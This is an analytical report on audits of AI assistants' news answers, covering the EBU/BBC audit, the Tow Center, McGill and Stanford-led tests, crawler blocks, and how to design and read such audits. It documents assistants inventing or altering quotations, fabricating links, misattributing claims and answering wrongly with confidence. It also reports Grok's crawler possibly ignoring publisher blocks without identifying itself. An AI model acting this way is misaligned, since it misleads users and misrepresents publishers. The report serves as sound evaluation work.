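A working link can also be of little use. Copilot cited a five-year-old German-language documentary in an English answer to the German broadcaster DW. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked about bird flu, Copilot linked to a page of Bing search results, so the user would have to do the research again.

### Gemini's missing sources

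Gemini often named a broadcaster without linking to it. When CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini credited CBC News three times, but none of its five links led to CBC. It linked the first of these claims to an NPR page. When DW asked about tariffs, Gemini gave the months in which DW had reported on them, but linked to the American network CBS.

Evaluators found incorrect or unverifiable claims about sources in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. In 42% of its answers, Gemini gave no link to a specific page. The two groups overlap, since an answer that says "according to RTBF" without giving a link belongs in both. Overall, 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with 24% of ChatGPT's and 15% each of Copilot's and Perplexity's.

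The audit's instruction to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible may have caused some of this. The EBU suspects that Gemini followed it in words only. In one answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS, Gemini wrote that Türkiye's status in the EU was too widely known to need a link to an NOS report. Without the instruction, Gemini probably would not have mentioned NOS.

But all four assistants received the instruction, and only Gemini reacted this way so often. The instruction is an even weaker explanation for the missing links. The BBC's questions included it too, yet only one of the 237 answers the BBC graded had no direct link. Across the audit, answers in English included links more often than answers in other languages, so language probably matters more. Asking the same questions with and without the instruction would show how much it contributed.

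Crediting the wrong outlet matters because people ask what a particular outlet has reported. If an assistant finds nothing from that outlet, it should say so and name the outlets it used instead.

### Changed and invented quotations

Words in quotation marks should be exactly what the speaker said. Of the 1,053 answers in the audit that contained direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with the quotations and another 28% had a lesser one.

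| Assistant | Answers with quotations | Answers with a significant quotation problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 290 | 59 | 20% |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 28 | 11% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 33 | 11% |
| Copilot | 190 | 8 | 4% |

Perplexity gave the BBC three faulty quotations in one answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham. Two of them, attributed to the trade union Unite and the city council, appear to be invented. The third altered a real statement by Unite's general secretary, Sharon Graham. She had spoken of "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation", which Perplexity changed to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". This would be a fair paraphrase, but Perplexity presented it as a quotation, and "drastic" is less angry than "savage".

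Small changes can also alter the meaning. ZDF had correctly quoted the European Parliament as saying that the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity changed this to "remain unmet", which turned a statement of principle into a judgment on Türkiye.

Some altered quotations probably come from journalists' summaries. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had called Donald Trump's tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau's words were "It's a very stupid thing to do", but several outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. An assistant that reads only those reports has to keep the quotation marks around "stupid" alone, as the journalists did.

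The BBC's earlier study seems to give a similar figure. Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy* reports that 13% of the quotations taken from BBC articles were altered or missing from the article. But that is a share of quotations, and the newer 12% is a share of answers. If 13% of quotations were wrong and an answer contained three, the chance of at least one error would be

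*1 − 0.87³ ≈ 34%.*

The later audit also counted only problems serious enough to mislead. The two figures therefore don't show whether assistants have become better at quoting.

### The wrong speaker, a missing report and a copied one

An assistant can quote someone accurately but credit the wrong person. Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, called her country's minerals deal with the US "balanced and fair". ChatGPT told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that Volodymyr Zelensky had said it, although the article it cited named Svyrydenko. A vague description of the speaker can also mislead. Perplexity quoted a "commentator" talking about Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that this person was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance.

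Assistants also attribute opinions to outlets that only reported them. Gemini told the Swedish broadcaster SVT that "critics, including SVT" believed Viktor Orbán had undermined democratic institutions. SVT had reported such criticism but had not made it. The Belgian broadcaster VRT quoted the economist Tom Simonts saying that the AI revolution wouldn't have happened without Nvidia, and Gemini attributed this view to VRT. Such an error damages a public broadcaster more than a wrong date does, because the broadcaster has a duty to be impartial.

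An assistant can also misrepresent an outlet by treating its silence as a statement, as when Perplexity treated 1tv.ge's silence about Elon Musk's salute as a denial. When assistants said an outlet had not covered a subject, it often had. ChatGPT wrongly told ZDF that ZDF had no information on questions about the World Cup. Perplexity told NRK that NRK had no coverage of the Myanmar earthquake, then listed search results that included NRK's own pages. The audit's instruction certainly encouraged such remarks, since an assistant would otherwise have no reason to discuss what NRK had published.

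Finally, an assistant may credit the outlet that republished a story instead of the one that reported it. Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" about articles that came almost entirely from news agencies and carried a joint byline such as "RTBF with AFP". RTBF did publish the articles, and they contain the claims, but the user can't tell that an agency did the reporting.

### Tracing an excerpt to its article

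*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, tested how well AI search tools credit sources, separately from how well they answer questions. The Tow Center took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, and asked them for the headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original among the first three results, so the task was easy for a traditional search engine.

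Over 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of the 200 excerpts it was given.

Invented links probably explain much of Grok 3's result. Of its 200 links, 154 led to error pages. An answer with the right article but the wrong link counted as partly incorrect. More than half of Gemini's answers also had invented or broken links.

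The tools rarely warned users that an answer might be wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers, so it gave no warning for at least 119 of its errors. It never declined to answer, while Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok correctly identified more articles than the free ones, but they also made more errors because they declined less often.

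Few people paste an excerpt into a chatbot and ask where it came from, and the Tow Center tested each excerpt only once with each tool. The products have also changed a great deal since the test in February 2025. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to today's assistants, but the test showed that a search tool could produce a complete and confident reference for an article it had not found.

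### Links without names in Canada

A year later, in *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) of McGill University studied how assistants credit Canadian journalism. They chose 140 articles from seven outlets, some free and some paywalled, and asked the cheaper models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI about each one, with web search on. The questions ranged from a general one about the subject to one that named the outlet, and half of them ended with "Please cite your sources."

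For general questions without that request, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. The models named the outlet that published the article in 1–16% of answers. ChatGPT named some Canadian source in 54% of answers but almost never the right newsroom. Depending on the model, 54–81% of answers covered enough of the article's own reporting that a reader might not need to open it.

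Naming rose sharply when the question named the outlet and asked for citations, but linking did not always rise with it.

| Model | Linked to a Canadian news site, general question | Linked to one, outlet named and citations requested | Named the outlet, outlet named and citations requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 69% | 95% |
| Claude | 66% | 64% | 97% |
| Grok | 45% | 91% | 74% |
| ChatGPT | 29% | 59% | 86% |

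Bridgman and Owen conclude that assistants could easily name their sources and that usually not doing so is a design choice. The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question already named the outlet. Their software only checked whether the name appeared in the answer, so "I couldn't find the *Toronto Star*'s article" would apparently count as naming the outlet.

The table gives indirect support to the EBU's suspicion, from its audit with the BBC, that Gemini responds to a request for a particular outlet mainly by repeating the outlet's name. When the question named an outlet, Gemini repeated the name nearly every time but linked to Canadian news no more often than when the question named none. The support is only indirect because the table covers a newer Gemini model than the audit did and counts links to any Canadian outlet, not just the one named.

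The linking figures may also not hold for stronger models. The researchers tested some in a small pilot and report no significant differences, but their p-value for links to Canadian sites is below 0.001, which would normally indicate a significant one.

In a separate test with web search off, the models showed at least some knowledge of stories from before their training cutoffs in 74% of answers. Of those answers, 92% mentioned no source. This is less of a fault than it seems, because a model may have learned about an event from dozens of texts and has no reliable record of which one supplied a given detail. Any outlet it named would be partly a guess. An assistant is more accurate if it says that the answer comes from its training data and then searches for a report it can cite.

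The researchers also tried ten questions in the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude apps. Claude found facts that the *Toronto Star* had reported about a cancelled housing project at a shopping mall, but credited them to *Toronto Life*, a free secondary source. The *Star* charges for access, so Claude may have had no other page to open. In that case, linking to *Toronto Life* was reasonable, but if that page credited the *Star*, the answer should have too.

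### Why more links do not mean more accuracy

In the Stanford-led test, the chatbot that linked to sources least often was among the most accurate. Suzgun and colleagues compared how often each chatbot gave at least one link with how many questions it answered correctly.

| System | Answers with a link | Rank for links | Rank for accuracy | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
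| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2% | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.2% | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With *n* systems and rank differences *d*,

*ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 24) ÷ (6 × 35) ≈ 0.31.*

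The p-value is 0.54, so two unrelated rankings would agree or disagree at least this strongly more than half the time. But six systems are too few to rule out a real connection, since the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The number of links per answer may also track accuracy better than the share of answers with a link. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate system, averaged 4.0 links, and GPT-4o mini, the least accurate, averaged 1.3.

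A better reason for doubt is that many links have little to do with the answer. VRT asked Perplexity about renaming the Gulf of Mexico and got nine links to VRT pages, but the answer used only three of them. The rest included articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012. Suzgun and colleagues also cite research on medical answers, where 30–50% of statements may lack adequate support from the sources given.

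Extra links can make an answer harder to check, because the user has to open more pages to find the one that supports a claim. A single link next to the claim is more useful than a list of nine at the end of the answer.

### Blocks, licences and redirects

Which outlet gets the credit also depends on which pages an assistant may read. Publishers can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to collect theirs. The file has no legal force, so it works only if AI companies follow it.

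The BBC restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies that use its content without permission. Every question in the Stanford-led test came from a BBC report, but GPT-5 cited the BBC in only 0.2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini never cited it. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5%. GPT-5 and Claude still got most of the questions right, so they evidently found the facts elsewhere.

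Suzgun and colleagues warn that Grok's high rate of citing the BBC doesn't prove that it searches better. A company that respects the BBC's wishes will cite it less, and Grok's rate may reflect looser crawling. They cite the security company DataDome, which found that asking Grok to fetch one page produced 16 requests from 12 internet addresses, none of which identified itself as xAI or Grok.

*Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, describes a similar split in answers to 100 news queries. The BBC was missing from ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers, but Perplexity used it for 36% of queries. Google's AI Overviews used it for 52.5% of the 61 queries that produced an overview. Google's two products may differ because publishers can block Gemini without affecting their place in Google Search. OpenAI told City AM that it respects the choice of publishers such as BBC News (*BBC left out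 of ChatGPT AI news sources*). Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that Perplexity cited the BBC even though the BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers.

When an outlet blocks an AI assistant's crawler, the assistant may still use its reporting but credit another site. *USA Today* blocks ChatGPT's crawler, but in the Tow Center's test ChatGPT cited a copy of a *USA Today* article on Yahoo News. Blocks sometimes seem to have no effect. Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from *National Geographic*'s paywalled articles, although the magazine blocks Perplexity's crawlers. Perplexity may have ignored the block or found the text elsewhere.

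Licences, under which AI companies pay publishers for content, don't guarantee correct credit either. The *San Francisco Chronicle* belongs to Hearst, which has a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the paper and gave no web address for that one. *Time*, which has deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately. In IPPR's test, the *Guardian*, another OpenAI partner, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. It also appeared in 53% of Gemini's, so the OpenAI licence may explain only part of its lead.

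Redirect links make sources harder to trace. Google's API returns links that pass through a Google address before reaching the publisher's page. Clicking one leads to the right page, but the address doesn't show which outlet published it, and Suzgun and colleagues could not analyse Gemini's sources as closely as those of other systems. Bridgman and Owen got round this by reading the site's name in a separate title field. An assistant can show users the source by writing the outlet's name beside the link.

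An assistant that can't open the original report can still credit it. For example, it can write "The BBC reported 180,000 evacuations, according to Yahoo News" so that the user knows who did the reporting and which page the assistant read. It should not write "according to the BBC" with a link to Yahoo, because that suggests it has read the BBC's report.

Some broadcasters in the EBU and BBC audit normally block AI crawlers, but they lifted those blocks while they collected answers. The assistants therefore had better access to these broadcasters' reports than they would have had when answering ordinary users.

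### What errors cost the outlet

In research the BBC published alongside the audit, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. People also hold both the AI company and the news organisation responsible for such errors. The question was hypothetical, and people may react differently to a real mistake, which they often won't notice. The risk is still unfair to the outlet, which didn't write the summary and had no chance to correct it.

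An assistant that wrongly credits a trusted outlet may also make a false claim far easier to believe. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK. More than 90% trusted an AI answer that cited a source they trusted completely, compared with about 25% for a source they neither trusted nor distrusted and about 10% for one they completely distrusted. A publishers' trade body commissioned the survey and has an interest in showing that AI companies need its members.

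Outlets also lose readers when an assistant credits a copy of their article instead of the original. The site that republished it gets the visit and any advertising income, even though another newsroom paid for the reporting. According to IPPR, publishers expect traffic from search engines to fall by 43% over three years, so the remaining visits matter more to them.

### Checking each claim before answering

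An assistant can catch many of these errors by checking its draft one claim at a time. It needs to check each claim, not just the answer as a whole, because small error rates add up. If an answer makes eight claims and each has a 95% chance of being credited correctly, the chance that all eight are right is only about 66% (0.95⁸).

For each claim, the assistant should find the passage on the linked page that supports it. If it finds none, it should look for a better page, remove the claim, or say that the claim comes from its training data. It should copy every web address from the search results and never write one from memory.

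The assistant should work out who made the claim and who reported it. The report may quote an official, and the outlet may have taken the report from a news agency. The user needs the official's name or role to judge the claim, and the agency's name to see whether two outlets are carrying the same report.

The assistant should check quotations word for word against the source page, which simple software can do. If the words differ, it should restore the original or remove the quotation marks. If it has translated the words, a paraphrase is usually safer. A statement that someone has *not* said or reported something needs its own source.

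Suppose an assistant has drafted this about the sunken ferry, an invented story from the previous section:

> The ferry's operator ignored safety warnings, according to the *Coast Herald*. The transport minister called the sinking "a completely avoidable disaster". The ship was 31 years old. The operator has refused to comment.

The draft links the first sentence to the *Herald* and the next two to a television station's report. The check finds a problem with every sentence.

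| Claim | What the assistant finds | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The operator ignored warnings, according to the *Herald* | The page is a reprinted agency report, and a union official makes the accusation | Credit the official and the agency |
| The minister called it "a completely avoidable disaster" | The opposition's transport spokesperson said, "This disaster was completely avoidable" | Change the speaker and restore the words |
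| The ship was 31 years old | The page doesn't give the ship's age, but a new search finds 29 years in the shipping register | Correct the age and link to the register |
| The operator has refused to comment | Neither page mentions a response from the operator | Say only that the search found no comment |

The corrected paragraph is hardly longer than the draft:

> A union official told the Meridian news agency that the ferry's operator had ignored safety warnings. The opposition's transport spokesperson said the disaster "was completely avoidable". The ship was 29 years old, according to the shipping register. I found no comment from the operator.

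Each of the first three sentences should have its own link. The first link should go to the agency's page if the assistant can open it, and otherwise to the copy in the *Herald*.

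## How broadcasters audit assistants, and how to read the results

Examples of bad answers show how an assistant can fail, but not how often. Measuring how often requires asking many questions under the same conditions and grading every answer, including the good ones. The audit by the EBU and the BBC is one of the largest attempts to do this for news. In its best-known result, journalists found a significant issue in 45% of answers. That category includes more than false answers, though many readers will take the figure to mean that 45% were false.

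### Collecting the answers

The organisers began with a long list of questions that BBC audiences often search for and added data from the EBU. They then cut the list to 30 core questions, choosing those on which the most broadcasters had published something an assistant could use. They did not consider difficulty or try to trick the assistants. Typical questions include "Can Trump run for a third term?" and "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?"

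Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Four asked the questions in English and the others translated them. Finland's Yle produced two sets of answers, one in Finnish and one in Swedish, which brought the total to 23 sets. Each set covered 30 questions and four assistants (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity), so there could have been 2,760 answers. Refusals, failed attempts and absent staff reduced that to 2,709. Some broadcasters also asked their own questions on local subjects. These produced another 353 graded answers, which most of the published percentages leave out.

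Staff entered each question in a new chat between 24 May and 10 June 2025 and began it with a prefix such as "Use NPR sources where possible." They used the free version of each assistant with its default settings, which meant GPT-4o for ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash for Gemini. The EBU considered adding Google's AI Overviews but found that Google often didn't show one for these questions.

### Grading and checking them

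The organisers removed the assistants' names and gave the answers to 271 journalists, about eleven answers each. The journalists graded five criteria:

- accuracy, with a separate question about direct quotations
- sourcing: whether the sources support the claims
- whether the answer separates opinion from fact
- editorialisation: whether the assistant adds a judgement that readers could attribute to the broadcaster
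- context: whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer

For each criterion, a journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists had to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so that later developments would not count against the assistant.

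Each broadcaster's coordinators briefed its journalists with written and video material from the central team, which defined "some" and "significant" issues and gave examples of the difference. Afterwards, the coordinators checked whether the journalist had given clear evidence for each significant issue and put it in the right category. They compared similar cases and consulted the journalist or the central team where the grades were inconsistent. The central team then checked the data again.

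This is a careful procedure, but the first check applied mainly to answers that a journalist had marked down. It was more likely to remove a wrongly flagged error than to find a serious one that the journalist had missed, so it probably lowered the 45% overall. The method appendix also doesn't describe any answers that two journalists graded independently. Without such a sample, readers can't tell how much a result depends on who graded the answers.

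### The Toolkit's account of a good answer

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* turns the journalists' comments into a guide for developers, newsrooms and researchers. According to the Toolkit, a good answer is accurate, gives the necessary context, distinguishes opinion from fact, and makes clear where its information comes from. Context includes conveying the right level of certainty, so an answer can fail on context even if all its facts are correct.

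The Toolkit then lists 38 kinds of error, each with a definition and one or two examples.

| Category | Kinds of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 | Presenting outdated information as current |
| Direct quotations | 4 | Altering a speaker's words |
| Context | 3 | Leaving out an important viewpoint |
| Opinion and fact | 2 | Attributing an opinion to the wrong person |
| Editorialisation | 1 | Adding a judgement that the source didn't make |
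| Sourcing | 14 | Citing a page that doesn't support the claim |
| Operation of the assistant | 6 | Changing the answer to suit the wording of the question |

These distinctions are useful because similar mistakes need different remedies. Copilot told CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It had correctly summarised a CBC article from 2023, so it needed a newer page. Gemini told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Gemini had the right source but misreported it, so a newer page wouldn't have helped.

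The last category includes both refusing a legitimate question and answering in an over-confident tone, and a developer who reduces one may increase the other. A list of errors isn't enough to decide how to balance them, because the developer also needs to know how common each error is and how much harm it does.

### The results by assistant

Of the 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue and another 36% had only lesser ones. Sourcing was the most common significant issue (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). The next table gives each assistant's rate of significant issues. Its facts column comes from the EBU's raw counts and leaves out quotations.

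| Assistant | Any criterion | Sourcing | Facts | Context | Opinion and fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% | 6% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% | 6% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% | 6% |

Gemini was by far the worst assistant overall, yet it had the lowest rate of serious factual errors. It lost this advantage when faulty quotations were included, which put all four assistants between 18% and 22%. The order in the first column therefore mostly reflects sourcing and is of very little use for judging which assistant gets the facts right.

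Gemini also raises the average. The other three had a significant issue in

*(0.37 × 675 + 0.36 × 678 + 0.30 × 681) ÷ 2,034 ≈ 34%*

of their answers. Gemini gave a quarter of all the answers but about 42% of those with a significant issue. The 45% is an average of four products with equal weight, and people don't use them equally. An average weighted by use in 2025 would probably have been closer to ChatGPT's 36%.

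The total is also lower than the separate rates might suggest, because serious problems tend to occur together. If problems on the different criteria were independent, about 58% of answers would have had at least one, but the actual figure is 45%. For example, when Radio France asked about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute, Gemini's answer had an unsuitable source, a wrong link, an altered quotation and no context, but this answer counts only once in the total.

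### How precise is the 45%?

If all the answers were independent, the usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* of *n* answers would be

*1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 2,709) ≈ 1.9 percentage points.*

That would put the true rate between about 43% and 47% if the answers were independent, but they are not. Each broadcaster's journalists graded about 118 answers, so one strict newsroom moves the result more than one strict journalist would. Each core question also accounts for about 90 answers, so a single hard question, such as the one about the Myanmar earthquake, can cause problems in many answers at once.

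The spread between broadcasters gives an idea of how much this matters. In the 23 sets, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67%. If chance alone separated them, the gap between the highest and lowest would typically be about 18 points, but it was 41. A gap that wide among 23 roughly bell-shaped results implies a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, so the margin for their average is

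*1.96 × 10.6 ÷ √23 ≈ 4.3 points.*

On this estimate, the 2,709 answers give about as much information as 500 independent ones. Adding the variation between questions in the same way brings the margin to around 5 points, so the rate for questions and broadcasters like these is probably between 40% and 50%. The calculation is rough, partly because the EBU's published results by question leave out sourcing. This margin doesn't change the audit's main message, but it means that a later audit that found 42% would not show an improvement.

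The EBU rightly warns against using the 23 sets to rank languages or broadcasters. Even without clustering, the margin of error for a single set is about 9 percentage points. A high rate could also mean that assistants are worse in that language, that the broadcaster's website is hard to search, or that its journalists are strict. The rate of serious accuracy problems ranged from 8% to 40%, although every broadcaster asked the same core questions. The EBU could have separated these explanations by having journalists from the strictest and most lenient newsrooms grade each other's answers, at least where the newsrooms shared a language.

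### The BBC's two rounds

The BBC had already tested the same four assistants by itself in December 2024, and Elliott (2025) describes that first round in *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*. The BBC let the assistants read its website and told them to use its articles where possible. BBC journalists who were experts on each question's subject then reviewed the answers, according to Owen (2025) of Harvard's Nieman Lab.

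*AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (Digital Content Next, 2025) reports significant issues in 51% of the assistants' answers and at least some issue in 91%. Gemini had the highest rate of significant issues, at more than 60%, and Perplexity had the lowest, at just above 40% (Tobitt, *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*, 2025). Among answers that cited the BBC, 19% introduced a factual error, such as a wrong number or date (Advanced Television, *Study*, 2025).

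The joint audit's 45% is not a sign of progress from 51%, because it covers other broadcasters and languages. The fair comparison uses only the BBC's own answers, 362 in the first round and 237 in the second. On those, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The margin for the difference is

*1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 ÷ 362 + 0.37 × 0.63 ÷ 237) ≈ 8 points,*

so the fall of 14 points could be anything from 6 to 22. The same formula gives the other margins in this table.

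| Significant issues in BBC answers | First round | Second round | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 51% | 37% | 14 ± 8 |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% | 6 ± 7 |
| Context | 22% | 13% | 9 ± 6 |
| Opinion and fact | 12% | 3% | 9 ± 4 |

The margins should be somewhat wider, since each question produced up to four answers. If *m* = 4 answers to the same question have a correlation *ρ* of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1.6. This widens the margin on the overall fall to about 10 points. The overall fall is still clearly more than chance, but the fall in accuracy problems isn't. Gemini's rate dropped from 46% to 25%, but ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve. ChatGPT's result isn't surprising, because it used GPT-4o in both rounds.

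Statistics can't show whether the assistants improved or the test got easier. The second round probably had fewer questions about developing stories, which would make the assistants look better. But it switched from paid to free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, which would probably make them look worse. The method and definitions also changed slightly. The assistants probably did improve, particularly at giving context and not presenting opinion as fact, but 14 points is not a reliable measure of how much.

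### Why another test gave much better scores

In the Stanford-led test, held just over eight months after the EBU and BBC collected their answers, the best chatbots answered about 95% of questions correctly. The two results seem contradictory because they measure different things. A journalist in the audit could mark down any part of a long answer for any of five reasons, while Suzgun and colleagues checked one fact in each reply and ignored the rest.

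The failure rate a newspaper reports can depend on what it counts as a failure. In one study, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% of the same answers contained a factual error.

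| Test | What counts as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | A significant issue on any criterion | 45% |
| EBU and BBC | A significant issue with accuracy | 20% |
| Stanford-led, all six chatbots | The wrong option out of five | 12% |
| Stanford-led, one day in April | A wrong answer in the chatbot's own words | 29–30% |
| Forum AI, elections | Any failure on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
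| Forum AI, elections | At least one factual error | 36% |

The closest comparison is between the audit's 20% of answers with serious accuracy errors and the 12% of wrong options in the Stanford-led test. The length of the answers alone could explain that gap. If an answer makes eight claims and each has a 2.8% chance of being seriously wrong, about 20% of answers will contain at least one serious error (1 − 0.972⁸). An assistant can therefore get nearly every fact right and still give many misleading answers.

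Most of the chatbots in the Stanford-led test were also newer and stronger than those in the audit, which used free products from spring 2025. But the Stanford-led test asked for small details from that day's news, such as where on a road in Kanpur a Lamborghini had crashed, while the broadcasters asked questions such as who the pope was. Nobody has run both tests on the same models, so we can't separate the effect of newer models from the effect of the method.

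### What happens without the options

Multiple choice makes a test easier, and Suzgun and colleagues measured by how much. On 6 April 2026, they asked the six chatbots one day's questions with and without the five options, which gave 850 pairs of answers. Three AI judges compared the free answers with the expected ones. The chatbots got 86.9% right with the options and 70.2–71.1% without them, depending on the judge, a fall of 16–17 points.

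The strongest systems lost the fewest points. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 and Grok 4 lost 13, while GPT-4o mini lost 22. The ranking of the six systems didn't change. Gemini 3 Pro's figure is less comparable because it answered only 100 questions in four languages, while the others answered 150 in six.

Lucky guesses can explain only part of the gap. If a chatbot that is right without options is also right with them, random guessing would have produced correct answers to a fifth of the other 29% of questions, raising the score to about 76%. With the options, more than half of those questions were answered correctly. A chatbot whose figure isn't among the options has a reason to search again, or it can pick the most plausible number from the list.

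But the free-response answers may also look worse than they are. Without options, a question can have more than one defensible answer, and the judges accepted only those equivalent to the BBC's. On the question about Indian merchant mariners, for example, sources give figures that differ in scope, and the chatbot can see from the options which kind is meant. Some of the 16–17 points are therefore due to vague questions rather than ignorance.

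The judges agreed unanimously on 94.7% of the answers, so the grading was consistent, but the test covered only one day of news. For users who type questions in their own words, about 70% is a better guide to these six systems than 87%. Suzgun and colleagues think the real rate could be even lower, because ordinary questions often lack a date and precise wording.

### Objections to the audit

The broadcasters had a stake in the results. Assistants compete with them for readers, and the audit's foreword includes a call for more control over how AI companies use news content and more prominence for public broadcasters. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. A journalist who believes AI companies take their work without permission may be quicker to call a fault "significant".

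Hiding the assistants' names does little about this, because the journalists still knew that an AI system had written every answer. The coordinators who checked the grades also worked for the broadcasters. A better reason to trust the results is that many of the faults are easy to verify. Anyone can confirm that Pope Francis was dead in late May 2025, or that a link leads to a page without the claim. The broadcasters also published raw counts and reported the improvement in the BBC's results. Bias is a bigger worry for context and editorialisation, where grades depend on taste. The Dutch broadcaster NOS marked ChatGPT down for describing some climate measures as "positive steps", which many readers would find harmless. But serious editorialisation affected only 6% of the answers that referred to a broadcaster's content, so removing that criterion would hardly change the total.

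The prefix is harder to defend as representative of ordinary use, since few people begin a question with "Use NPR sources where possible." The broadcasters added it to see how assistants treat their reporting, and they did not mark an assistant down for using other outlets. But the prefix gave the assistants more opportunities to misrepresent a broadcaster. In 288 of the 464 answers with significant factual problems, the assistant misreported an article from the broadcaster grading the answer.

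The prefix may have changed the substance of answers too. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Trump's trade war mainly targeted Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that it mainly targeted the European Union. But the assistant, language and location also differed, so the prefix may not be the cause. In the Canadian audit by Bridgman and Owen, chatbots were far more likely to name an outlet when the prompt named it and asked for sources, so small changes in a prompt can change results. The prefix can't easily explain the fall between the BBC's two rounds, though, because the BBC gave a similar instruction in both.

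Paying customers may get better answers than the audit suggests. The EBU replies that accurate news should be available to everyone, and that most people probably use the free version. Those are good reasons to test free products, but they also mean that the 45% figure doesn't measure the best answers these companies could give in 2025.

The audit's age is a bigger weakness than any of these objections. The EBU published it on 21 October 2025, more than four months after the last answer was collected. By then, ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to a basic version of GPT-5. The EBU acknowledges the problem and says future audits need to be faster and more frequent.

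In October 2025, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026, at an event alongside a UN meeting on AI in Geneva, it called for "enforceable accountability" from AI companies, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) supports that call with the October 2025 figures. That suggests the EBU had no newer round to cite. The 45% figure is a sound measurement of four free products in spring 2025, but it is outdated as an error rate for today's assistants, and using outdated figures is one of the errors listed in the Toolkit.

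The audit also lacks a baseline. Journalists and search engines make mistakes too, and unless auditors grade their work by the same criteria, nobody can say whether a user would be better informed without an assistant. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots did better than search engines in a later propaganda test by NPR and NewsGuard, but that test covered only false stories. An audit of ordinary news questions could include articles by human journalists among the answers, without telling the graders which were which.

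### Planning a new audit

Someone planning another round first has to decide whether it should measure change or describe the present. Repeating old news questions is a poor way to measure change, because they become easier for newer models. "Who is the Pope?" was a good test in May 2025 because the answer had just changed. A model trained in 2026 will be able to answer it from training data, so its score would rise even if it had become no better at detecting new events. A planner could instead replace each question with a new one of the same kind, such as one about an office that changed hands in the past month.

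The number of answers depends on how small a change the planner wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% level, each round needs about

*n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

independent answers. A fall from 51% to 37% needs about 190 per round, so the BBC's samples were large enough. A fall from 45% to 40% needs about 1,530, or roughly 2,450 if each question goes to four assistants and their answers are correlated as in the earlier example. More questions are worth more than more answers to the same questions. With the total number of answers fixed, 120 questions instead of 30 would halve the part of the error that comes from the choice of questions.

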